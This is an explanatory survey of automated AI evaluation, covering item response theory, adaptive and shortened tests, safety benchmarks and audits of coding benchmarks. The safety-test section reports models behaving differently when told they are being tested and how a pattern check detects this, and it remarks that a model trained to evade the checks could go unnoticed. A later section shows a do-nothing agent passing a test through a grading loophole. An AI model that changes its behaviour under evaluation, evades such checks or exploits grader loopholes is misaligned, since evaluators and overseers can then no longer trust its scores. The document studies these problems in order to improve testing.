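# Automated assessment of AI systems at scale: methods, limits and the validity of model-graded tests

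## What it means to assess an AI system automatically

Automated assessment is the testing of AI systems by software. A program gives a system questions or tasks, collects the responses and turns them into a score, without a person reading every answer. The nearest thing to an official definition is in *Best Practice* (2026), which defines automated evaluations as those that reach a score "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, issued the document in July 2026 for testers who assess models they did not build.

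Developers use automated tests to see whether a new version of a system improves on the last one, buyers use them to choose between products, and governments use them to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers these tests particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every purpose.

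### An example and its vocabulary

Suppose a public health body wants to compare 1,000 chatbots that give medical advice. It asks each chatbot the same 500 questions every month, because the chatbots keep changing, and so has 500,000 answers to grade each month. If a nurse spent three minutes on each answer, the grading would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 156 nurses. Asking each question five times, to check whether a chatbot's advice is consistent, would require about 780 nurses, more than any health body would hire for the task.

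Each of the 1,000 chatbots is a *system*, meaning a model together with its instructions, tools, settings and version. An *item* is a single question, such as "I took my blood-pressure tablet twice this morning by mistake. What should I do?" A *run* is one attempt by one system at one item, and the *transcript* is the record of that run. A plain chatbot's transcript may hold only the question and the answer, while the transcript of a system that looks things up or works in several steps also includes every search and intermediate result. Such a system needs a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act more than once before it finishes.

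A *grader* is whatever turns an output into a score. It can be a fixed rule (such as a few lines of code that check whether the system picked option B), a person, or another language model, which is called a *judge* in this role. Judges usually work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. For the question about the tablet, the criteria might be whether the system finds out which medicine the person took and whether it describes the symptoms that call for urgent help.

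A *human label* is a person's verdict on an output, in this case a nurse's. Testers use it as the reference for checking the other graders, but it isn't definitive, since two nurses can read the same answer and disagree.

These terms are not standard across the field. The network uses "testing run" for a whole set of tests, and many engineers call an item a "sample". Comparing two published figures for "number of runs" therefore requires knowing what each tester counted.

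### Why the number of systems keeps growing

The company Hugging Face runs a website that hosts AI models anyone can download. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. The total grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or by about 2,500 models a day, according to an account of the company's summer report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn, 2026).

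Most of these models need no testing because hardly anyone uses them. According to the same source, 85.6% had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The count also includes models for images, speech and many other uses besides chat. Even so, 1.5% of 2.96 million is about 44,000 models in real use, and the total excludes the many commercial models whose developers sell access and publish no files.

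Much of the growth consists of variations on existing models. Developers train a published model further, or they shrink it by *quantisation*, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision so that it fits on a cheaper machine. Constellation Research, quoting the summer report, put the number of derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, at 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 more arriving each day. By the end of November the figure had passed 170,000, according to the news site 凤凰网 (ifeng, 2026). A tester cannot assume that a derivative behaves like the original model, because further training is meant to change behaviour and quantisation sometimes changes it by accident.

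Counting models still undercounts systems, because one model can be used in any number of them. If 20 models can each be given one of five sets of instructions, one of two ways of looking up medical documents and one of five settings for how long to reason before answering, there are 1,000 possible chatbots. Each could give a different answer to the person with the tablets.

Test results can also depend on how a provider configures a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, because one of them quantises it or limits how much text it can take in. It therefore wants testers to record the provider, the model's version, its reasoning effort and whether its safeguards were on. A provider can also change its configuration without changing the product's name, and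 the change may not show in average scores. This gives the health body a good reason to repeat its test every month, even when no company has announced an update to its chatbot.

The tester often sees none of this from outside. The glossary of NIST (2025) calls the thing under test an "application", meaning a system that the agency reaches over an API, the connection through which one program sends requests to another. There may be one model or several behind the API.

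With agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, the scaffold can affect the score as much as the model does. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's site, describes what an agent test measures as the product of the model, the scaffold and the budget of text that the model may use. In one of its examples, two different agents scored 28.5% and 57.6% on GAIA, a set of questions that call for web search and other tools. These two scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. That hardly matters to a buyer, who gets the combination, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to say that model A is better than model B.

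Developers also test models that they never release. During training they save copies, called *checkpoints*, and test them to see whether the model is still improving. The best-documented public case is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a set of 16 language models released so that others could study how abilities develop during training. The researchers saved one copy of each model at the start, ten during the first 512 training steps (after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and then one every thousand steps, which makes 154 checkpoints per model and 2,464 in all.

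Researchers do test checkpoints in bulk. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words, tested all 154 checkpoints of a very small Pythia model that was not among the original 16. The researchers could also use nine further training runs of each model, with different random starting points, to check whether a finding was a fluke of one run. For small models, testing every checkpoint can take more computation than training did.

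### Three jobs for a program

A test has three stages: choosing or writing the items, running them, and grading the outputs. A program can do any of these without doing the others.

Running the tests was the first stage to be automated, and the least disputed. Free software such as Inspect or Moonshot sends each item to each system, handles dropped connections and saves the transcripts. The health body could hardly do without it, because 500,000 questions are too many to paste into chat windows by hand. Errors can still occur at this stage. A misconfigured limit may cut a system's answers short, or a safety filter may react to the name of a drug and make the system refuse harmless questions. Both errors look like poor medical knowledge in a table of averages. Evaluators can identify them by reading transcripts, especially those of failed runs.

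Choosing the items is harder to automate, and many testers use an existing public test instead of writing their own. The network's guidance is written for testers who do this and doesn't cover building new tests. A program can also draw items at random from records of real conversations, or a language model can write them. In either case, somebody should check that the 500 questions resemble what patients ask.

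The network's definition of an automated evaluation depends on who grades the answers. If nurses write all 500 questions and a judge model marks the answers, the evaluation is automated. Having a model write the questions and software put them to the chatbots would not make it automated if nurses still marked every answer. The definition rules out only a human verdict on each item, so people can still write the rubric, or mark a sample of answers to see whether the judge can be trusted, which the network expects them to do.

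Choosing an automatic grader also affects which items go into the test. The network cautions that once testers decide to automate, they tend to pick whatever a machine can score easily. The health body can check with a line of code whether an answer names the right drug. It is harder to score whether the answer would stop a frightened person from doing something rash, so testers are more likely to leave that out.

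### From shared words to language models

Automatic grading of free text is older than chatbots. In 2002, researchers at IBM introduced BLEU, which scores a machine translation by counting how many of its words and short phrases also occur in a human translation of the same text. In 2004, ROUGE applied a similar method to summaries. These measures are fast and cost almost nothing to use, and over thousands of sentences they gave developers a usable sign of whether a translation program was improving.

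Word-overlap scores work badly on advice. If the reference answer is "You should not take a second tablet today", a chatbot that replies "You should take a second tablet today" scores very well, because it uses only words from the reference, in the same order. One that replies "Skip any further dose until tomorrow" scores zero, because it shares no words with the reference. Around 2019 researchers began to compare words by meaning, using numerical representations from language models, so that "dose" could count as close to "tablet". This helped with paraphrase but much less with a missing "not", and it still required a reference answer for every item.

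OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and that month the developers of Vicuna, an open chatbot, used it to compare their chatbot's answers with those of its rivals on 80 questions. MT-Bench, a set of test conversations judged by GPT-4, followed in June, and the use of language models as judges spread quickly. A model judge can grade answers that nobody foresaw, and it doesn't need a reference answer. Its instructions are in ordinary language, so a nurse, for example, could write and correct them without programming.

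The drawback is that the grader is now an AI system too. Changing its version, instructions or settings makes it a different grader, just as it would make a chatbot a different system. If the health body switches to a newer judge in April, a chatbot's score may change even though the chatbot has not. The network therefore wants the same criteria and the same graders for every system in a comparison, even where testers have good reason to vary the prompts. A fixed rule gives the same verdict each time, and the network reserves AI judges for items whose answers a program cannot verify.

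### Reliability and validity

A test has *reliability* if it gives the same result again when nothing relevant has changed, and *validity* if it measures the right thing. Suppose a learner driver takes the written theory test on Monday and again on Thursday, and scores 46 out of 50 both times. The test is reliable, and it is valid for judging whether the learner knows the road signs. But the score is of little use for judging whether the learner can reverse a van into a parking space, and taking the test a third time would not change that. Validity therefore depends on what a score is used for.

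The chatbot test can be unreliable in two ways. First, the system may answer the same question differently on a second run. Testers can lower the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is, but some variation remains even at zero, partly because providers process many users' requests together in batches. Second, the judge may grade the same answer differently on a second pass. Repeating the runs reveals the first problem, and regrading the same answers reveals the second.

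Engineers also use "reliability" to describe a product rather than a test, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Researchers at Princeton University, in a comment on NIST's draft guidance, quote the agency's definition of reliability as the ability of an item to "perform as required, without failure" over a given time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites an example from τ-bench, a test built on customer-service tasks, in which an agent's performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the measure was consistency over eight runs. A perfectly reliable test could show that such an agent is unreliable by producing the same two figures every time.

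Validity is harder to check, because repeating a test does not show whether it is valid. The network distinguishes *construct validity*, whether a test measures the concept it is meant to measure, from *external validity*, whether results under test conditions carry over to ordinary use. The health body's 500 questions may lack construct validity if they reward textbook knowledge rather than safe advice. They may also lack external validity, because they are likely to be tidier than the messages of real patients, who leave out the name of the medicine and mention chest pain only at the end.

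Suppose, finally, that the judge grades 5 in every 100 answers incorrectly. The body then receives 25,000 wrong verdicts a month, about 25 for each chatbot. If the errors are random, they affect good and bad chatbots alike and mostly preserve the ranking. But if the judge favors long, confident answers, long-winded chatbots gain every month. The ranking then comes out nearly the same each time, and that consistency can be mistaken for accuracy. Another 500 questions would reduce the random error but not the bias toward long answers.

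## Estimating the scores of many systems from fewer test items

Running a test costs money even when nobody reads the answers, because every answer takes computing time. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University tested 30 language models on HELM, a large collection of question sets. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, they paid between $85 and $10,926 per model in API fees, and the total was roughly $100,000, including processor time for the models they ran themselves.

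Agents cost more to test because each run may involve dozens of steps. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across 9 models and 9 tests, or about $1.84 a run. If the health body's chatbots were agents at that average price, its 500,000 monthly answers would cost about $920,000. Costs also vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that, in a set of 50 software repairs, the price of a single task ranged from $0.08 to $32 depending on the model and the scaffold. More expensive agents aren't reliably better. On a test of web browsing, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

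The $40,000 paid for only one run per task, which cannot show whether an agent would succeed a second time. Eight runs per task would have cost about $320,000. On PaperBench, where agents must reproduce published machine-learning research, eight runs would raise the cost of testing one agent from about $9,500 to more than $75,000. Testers who want to repeat runs or test more systems therefore have a strong reason to use fewer test items.

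### Sampling the questions

The simplest way to shorten a test is to draw some of its items at random. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, tried this on the HELM scores of 37 models, redrawing the items a thousand times to see how much the ranking changed. A tenth of the items gave nearly the same ranking as the full set, and a four-hundredth still sorted the models into the same small groups. They then built a procedure, later known as Flash-HELM, that gives a new model a short first test and tests it more thoroughly only if it looks likely to finish near the top. This cut computation by a factor of up to 200 with minor changes to the ranking.

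The top place was the exception, because models in neighbouring positions often swapped even when Perlitz and colleagues used every item. They concluded that HELM could not reliably identify the best model. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computation was enough to keep the average error under 5%. The researchers also advised against saving money by dropping whole subject areas, since a different choice of HELM's 16 areas would probably have changed both the ranking and the winner.

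A random sample of test items can estimate a system's score well because its precision depends on the number of items sampled and hardly at all on the size of the pool. A system that would answer 80% of 14,000 questions correctly will usually score within 8 points of that on 100 random ones, and the margin would be the same if the pool held a million. That margin is small enough to distinguish a good chatbot from a bad one, but too large to distinguish between two good ones. To get a more precise estimate from 100 questions, a tester has to choose them well or learn more from each answer.

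### Item response theory

*Item response theory* offers a way to do both. It is a statistical model that estimates a test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together, and examiners have used it for decades in tests such as the SAT. Its two-parameter version gives the probability P that a system answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The parameter a is the item's *discrimination*, which sets how steeply that chance rises as ability passes the difficulty. The higher a is, the better the item separates systems just below its difficulty from those just above it. A low a is sometimes caused by a wrong answer key.

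Researchers fit all these numbers at once to a table with one row per system and one column per item, where 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one. Once they have a and b for every item, they can estimate a new system's ability from whichever items it has answered. They can also examine judges this way by putting them in the table in place of systems.

The model also gives the amount of information that an item carries about a system of a given ability:

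information = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item gives the most information about a system that has an even chance of passing it. For a system with θ = 0, an item with a = 1.5 and difficulty 0 has a P of 0.5 and information of 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56. An item with the same a but difficulty 3 has a P of about 0.011 and information of about 0.024. The first item gives 23 times as much information because the system will almost certainly fail the second, and a failure that predictable adds very little to what the tester knows about the system.

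Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. Twenty-five matched items would give a standard error of 0.27. Twenty-five of the hard items would give 1.28, which is too imprecise to be useful on a scale where most systems lie between −3 and 3.

Estimated ability and percentage correct usually rank systems in much the same order, but not always. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show two models that both answered 83.3% of a test of everyday reasoning correctly. One has an estimated ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6, because the first did better on the harder and more discriminating items. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage over plain accuracy, but whether it is one depends on how the system will be used. A chatbot that solves rare diagnostic puzzles but makes mistakes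 on routine questions about tablets could earn a higher ability score than one that gets the routine questions right, though the health body would probably prefer the second.

In *tinyBenchmarks*, the best-known early use of this approach on language models, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) cut MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,000 items in dozens of subjects, to 100 items. They used the records of models that had already taken the full test to fit parameters for each item, then grouped items with similar parameters into 100 clusters and kept the item nearest the centre of each. A new model answers only those 100 items, and each answer is weighted by the size of the item's cluster.

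The researchers could also estimate the model's ability from its answers and use the fitted curve to predict the rest. Suppose a model answers 70 of the 100 items correctly, and the curve predicts 68% on the 13,900 items it was not given. The estimated score is (70 + 9,452) / 14,000, or 68.0%. Nearly all of that figure is predicted, so its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the curve. For models released in the weeks around New Year 2024, the average error was under 2 percentage points.

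Li and colleagues later rated the curves' fit as poor on all five tests they examined. They attribute this to tinyBenchmarks estimating up to 15 separate abilities from only 395 models.

### Adaptive testing

A fixed set of 100 items must contain easy ones for weak models and hard ones for strong models, so every model wastes part of its test. *Adaptive testing* picks the items for each model as it goes along. The procedure that Li and colleagues use runs as follows:

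1. The program assumes an ability of 0, the middle of the scale, and picks the item whose difficulty is closest to that.
2. The model answers and the program scores the answer.
3. The program updates the estimate. With an item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5, and the usual starting assumption that abilities follow a bell curve, a correct answer raises the estimate to about 0.5 and a wrong one lowers it to about −0.5.
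4. The program works out how much information each unused item would carry at the new estimate, and picks one at random from the best five. The random choice keeps it from leaning on the same few items for every model.
5. It goes back to step 2, and stops when the standard error falls below a chosen limit. Every model answers at least 30 items and none answers more than 500.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on models still in training. They fitted the item parameters to the results of 102 language models on six public tests, then applied the method to 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models.

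One measure was how well a model's rank on one test predicted its rank on a second test of the same ability. With 10 random items and plain accuracy, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring by ability instead of accuracy reduced the error to 14.1 places, and also choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the full method reduced the error only from 9.1 places to 8.3, since a sample of that size is good enough without it.

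Choosing items adaptively had a larger effect on noise. A training curve should rise fairly smoothly, but the measured curve jumped about three times as much between checkpoints with 100 random items as with 100 adaptive ones. The fixed tinyBenchmarks set was noisier than the random items. The adaptive method also avoided mislabelled questions, because an item with a wrong answer key tends to have low discrimination. A random sample of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive sample of the same size.

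Li and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with more than 3,000 finished models. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference with 5,600 items, their adaptive method needed 41 items and came closer to the ability estimated from the full test than 100 random items did. The advantage looks smaller in percentage scores, which is how most people read a test. The adaptive method missed the full score by 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, its average error was slightly larger than that of the random items (2.3 points against 2.1), though it used half as many questions. Any sensible sample would have allowed much of the reduction from 5,600 HellaSwag items to 41.

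### Shorter safety tests

Safety tests are a harder problem because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so most models pass most items. In *Anthropic Red Team*, a set of hostile conversations, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Hofmann and colleagues' method to this set and five others. They asked how many items it took for the ranking of ten held-out models to reach a correlation of 0.90 with the full-test ranking, where 1 means an identical order.

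Adaptive selection needed only six of the 5,694 items in AIR-Bench 2024 to reach the target. On other tests, it usually reduced the number of items by 80% to 95%. But it did not always beat random selection. On HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help, random items did as well. On SafetyBench, a large multiple-choice test, about 556 random items reached the target, while 3,000 adaptively selected items gave a worse ranking, at 0.82.

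Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) are more positive about HarmBench in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They fitted curves to the answers of up to 192 models on eight safety tests and found that about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the scores on HarmBench and two other tests with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. The two groups used different sets of models, and one measured the ranking while the other mainly measured the score. Both groups agree that the advantage of adaptive selection fades quickly. By 50 items, random selection matched or beat it in estimating scores on five of the eight safety tests.

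More importantly, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found evidence against the assumption that each system has one ability. A single underlying factor explained 47% of the differences between models across the eight tests, while three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which gives credit for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model can raise its average on a suite made up mostly of refusal tests by refusing more requests of every kind. A medical chatbot that did this would turn away the person who took two tablets. The researchers want testers to report the abilities separately and to justify the weights in any total score.

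The fitted curves can also be used to check whether a system has changed. With 40 items from each test, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could tell apart 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs of models in their core group, so the check would usually detect a provider secretly swapping one model for another. In some runs, they also told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. When a model changed its behaviour on only some items, its pattern of passes and failures was improbable for any single ability level, and a check for such patterns detected at least 80% of these runs. The same check detected only 35% of runs in which a model became more cautious on every item, but comparing the model with its earlier ability detected most of the rest. These models were following an instruction, and a model trained to evade the checks might be much harder to detect.

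### Systems that took different tests

Plain averages are comparable only if the systems answered the same items. Item response theory can compare systems that answered different items, because its estimate of ability accounts for how hard those items were. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, uses this approach in its Capabilities Index to place systems on one scale, even if no two took the same set of tests. The index treats a whole test much as the formula above treats one item. Each test has a difficulty and a slope, each system has a capability, and the same S-shaped curve converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score.

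Suppose that system A took only test X and scored 73%, and system C took only test Y and also scored 73%. System B took both, and scored 50% on X and 27% on Y. If both tests have a slope of 1, B's scores imply that Y is one unit harder than X. A and C are each one unit above the difficulty of the test they took, so C's estimated ability is one unit higher than A's. This comparison depends entirely on B, because no other system took both tests. In practice the slopes are unknown too, and estimating them requires many systems with overlapping tests. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so a ten-point gap is meaningful only in comparison with other gaps.

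The method also assumes that B was the same system on both occasions. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) put the MMLU records of HELM and of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of downloadable models, on one scale. They found that estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two, which had run and scored the test differently. When the systems that link two tests shift like this, every estimate that depends on the link shifts too. A single index also has the weakness seen in the safety tests. A system that is brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at everything else gets one number, which doesn't accurately describe its ability in mathematics or in anything else.

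### Why agent tests shrink less

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers have shortened question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while preserving the ranking of systems, but agent tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. The figure for agent tests comes from Ndzomga, whose own results are slightly lower. The method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, a reduction by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3.

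Ndzomga's rule keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents have solved. This follows from the information formula, since P(1 − P) at a pass rate of 30% is still 84% of its maximum. The rule needs no further calculation, so it suits tests that only a few dozen agents have taken. Averaged over seven tests and several ways of holding out agents, the short version's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the full one, and at 0.87 in the worst case. With random selection, the correlation fell as low as 0.54. Choosing the hardest tasks was the worst method, because nearly all agents fail them.

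Most of the gap between 200-fold and 3-fold reductions comes from the original lengths of the tests. MMLU has 14,000 items, while agent tests often have between 45 and 300. Ndzomga's shortened versions keep between 15 and 95 tasks, which is no longer than the 100 items of tinyBenchmarks. Agent tests start with few tasks because each one costs so much to run, and for the same reason even 50 tasks remain expensive.

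With agents, a new scaffold can change which tasks are easy, so difficulties measured on old scaffolds become partly unreliable. Ndzomga found that this harms predicted scores far more than rankings. Depending on how the agents were split between calibration and testing, the best methods kept a rank correlation between 0.90 and 0.96, while R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, fell from 0.90 to as little as 0.54. Ndzomga therefore advises publishing only rankings from the short version and returning to the full test after a large jump in ability. The rule fails when a test has too few tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only 4 such tasks out of 65.

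Some tests can hardly be shortened. Evaluating one new model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, requires 80 training runs of 12 hours each. Leaving out some runs narrows what the test covers, and no general method avoids that.

### What the estimates depend on

Every method here except plain random sampling needs item-by-item results from earlier systems that took the full test. Ndzomga estimates that 5 to 10 agents must take the full test before the short one becomes usable, and about 15 before it is stable. The short test therefore saves nothing if only a handful of systems will ever be tested.

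The results often exist already, but most leaderboards publish only averages. Ndzomga asks test organisers to release one plain file with a row for each agent and task, giving the outcome, scaffold, model and date. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that if testers used each other's expensive results even twice, they would save more than all the compression methods combined. It promotes Every Eval Ever, a shared format with converters for logs from common testing software such as Inspect. A file of passes and failures need not reveal the questions, so organisers who keep their questions secret could share results too.

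Even with complete sharing, the number of test-takers stays small. An examination board may calibrate a question on thousands of students, whereas a test for language models may have only tens or hundreds of distinct models. Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking one model the same question many times doesn't help, because it reduces the noise in that model's answer without adding another test-taker. Many models are also closely related, as the 170,000 derivatives of Qwen suggest, and treating them as independent makes the estimates of question difficulty look more certain than they are.

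Calibration also becomes less accurate as newer models appear. When Li and colleagues fitted one test on models released before May 2024 and applied it to later ones, the error in ability rose by half, from 0.084 to 0.126 at their strictest setting, and the error in percentage terms rose from 3.2 points to 4.4. That is tolerable, but those later models were only slightly newer than the ones used for calibration, and the systems of late 2026 are much newer. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every item that all the calibration models failed gets the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches those items, and the method cannot tell which of them are harder. Calibration is therefore weakest for the most capable systems, which matter most to anyone worried about dangerous abilities. Those systems still need the full test or a new one.

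A ranking can have a rank correlation above 0.90 with the true order even when every system is in the wrong place. For example, if ten systems are ranked with first and second swapped, third and fourth swapped, and so on down the list, the correlation is still 0.94. That is good enough for sorting 1,000 chatbots into rough bands, but not for choosing the winner of a contract.

A perfect correlation would show only that the short test agrees with the long one, including any bias in the long test's judge. Ndzomga argues that rankings are still more reliable than scores, because an error that stretches or shifts the whole scale doesn't change the order. This holds only for errors that affect all systems alike, which excludes a loophole that raises one scaffold's score but not another's. Ndzomga also cites research that found faulty tasks or faulty grading in seven of ten widely used agent tests.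 Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that reproducing a safety test with fewer items does not show that the test predicts safety in use.

### Accuracy on these questions and on all such questions

All these methods try to estimate the score on the full test, whose questions are themselves a sample of a larger set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that testers tend to treat as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the test might have contained.

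This difference determines how large the error bars should be. Suppose a chatbot answers 400 of the health body's 500 questions correctly, and would give exactly the same answers if asked again. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty, because the body asked every question in the benchmark. But patients will ask other questions, and the 500 are only a sample of what they might ask. For accuracy on that wider set, the usual formula gives a margin of about 3.5 percentage points either way. Two chatbots can therefore differ clearly on the test even when the evidence doesn't show which would do better with patients. NIST notes in its summary of *New Report* that this can happen with real pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

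Running each question several times reduces only the part of the uncertainty that comes from inconsistent answers to the same question. If that inconsistency accounts for three eighths of the variation in the chatbot's results, and differences in question difficulty account for the rest, five runs per question would narrow the margin from 3.5 points to 2.9. Spending the same budget on 2,500 different questions, asked once each, would narrow it to 1.6. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how consistent a system is, but they are a poor way to measure its average performance unless new questions are hard to come by.

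Keller and colleagues estimate these parts with *generalized linear mixed models*, a type of regression common in other sciences but rare in AI testing. The model treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from a wider population of questions, which lets testers estimate how much questions vary from the results of all the systems together. Like item response theory, to which it is closely related, it yields an ability for each system and a difficulty for each item. On the results of 22 leading models on three tests, it gave nearly the same estimates of accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower error bars. It also requires extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, which the tester has to check.

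The same analysis can show differences between sets of questions that have similar average scores. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. In one set, word problems about small tables, the models mostly answered each question consistently, and the questions varied a good deal in difficulty. In the other, which asks whether an argument is logically valid, the questions were more alike in difficulty, and the models' answers changed more often from one run to the next. A developer could improve the first score by working on the questions that the models reliably fail. The second set has fewer such questions, because a model that fails a question on one run may well pass it on the next.

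## Tests scored by fixed rules

Every method for shortening a test starts from a table of passes and failures, so any mistakes in the table carry over into the shortened test. For many tests, a fixed rule determines each entry at almost no cost.

### What a rule can check

The simplest kind of rule is *answer matching*. Suppose the health body asks which painkiller suits a certain patient and searches each reply for the word "paracetamol". The rule fails an American chatbot that recommends acetaminophen, which is the same drug, and passes one that warns the patient against paracetamol. Testers can reduce such errors by asking for the final answer in a set form, but then a correct answer in the wrong form fails. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which hidden assumptions about the form of answers lowered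 measured performance by 5.3%. A match also shows only that the final answer is right, and a system that guesses on a question with four options will be right a quarter of the time.

For code, the usual rule is a set of *unit tests*, short programs that run the system's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Passing them shows that the code works on those inputs. *Fuzz testing* runs the system's code and a version known to be correct on random inputs and compares the results, but this helps only if the inputs vary in the right ways. KernelBench, which tests how well systems write code for graphics processors, varied the numbers it fed in but never the shape of the tables that held them. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct code by about 31 percentage points.

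An agent that books flights or edits websites changes its environment, so the grader checks the *final state*, for example the database of a simulated airline. This shows what the agent changed, but not how it made the changes or what it told the customer. The method also works only while the environment stays as the tester set it up. OSWorld, a test of computer use, sent agents to real websites, some of which later changed. Those changes broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on that part of the test by 28 points.

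### False passes and false fails

A grader's *false pass rate* is the share of bad outputs that it passes, and its *false fail rate* is the share of good outputs that it fails. These errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose a rule has a false pass rate of 20% and a false fail rate of 10%, and a chatbot gives 70 good answers and 30 bad ones. The rule passes 63 of the good answers and 6 of the bad ones. The chatbot scores 69%, one point below the correct score of 70%, although 13 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

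A better chatbot with 90 good answers would score 81 + 2 = 83%, so the rule shrinks a real gap of 20 points to 14. The better chatbot loses more points because it gives fewer bad answers for the rule to pass by mistake. As systems improve, false fails make up a larger share of the scoring errors.

The original version of τ-bench, the customer-service test, had a serious problem with false passes. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. A good agent looks up the rules and refuses. The grader passes an agent on these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. The empty-response agent passes 6% of the retail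 tasks. Testers can easily catch this kind of mistake by running a do-nothing agent before any real one.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming agents, has well-documented false fails. In each of its 500 items, the agent gets a real bug report and the project's code from before the fix. The agent writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, which passes or fails on unit tests that the agent never sees. In one item, the agent has to make a diagram tool show what type of data each variable holds. The programmers' original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The name isn't in the bug report, so an agent fails if it solves the problem with a function called anything else.

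### Audits of two coding tests

The `get_annotation` case comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when it asked software engineers to review 1,699 older items and kept 500. For the new audit, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 items that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these items. In 35.5% of the items, the tests required details of the solution that the agent had no need to copy. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not specified in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

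The 59.4% applies only to items that a strong model often failed, so it overstates the problem for the test as a whole. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 items, so at least 16% of the full 500 are affected. An agent that solved every problem as described, but never guessed the hidden requirements, would score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the test, partly for this reason and partly because models had seen some of the items in training.

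OpenAI's audit could reveal little about false passes because it left out the items that o3 reliably passed. To study false passes, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes go into a project's code, to review patches. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 by human programmers, without knowing which came from AI. Nearly all the AI patches had passed the tests, and the projects had originally accepted all the human ones.

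The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, which shows how much these decisions vary. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores on average. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

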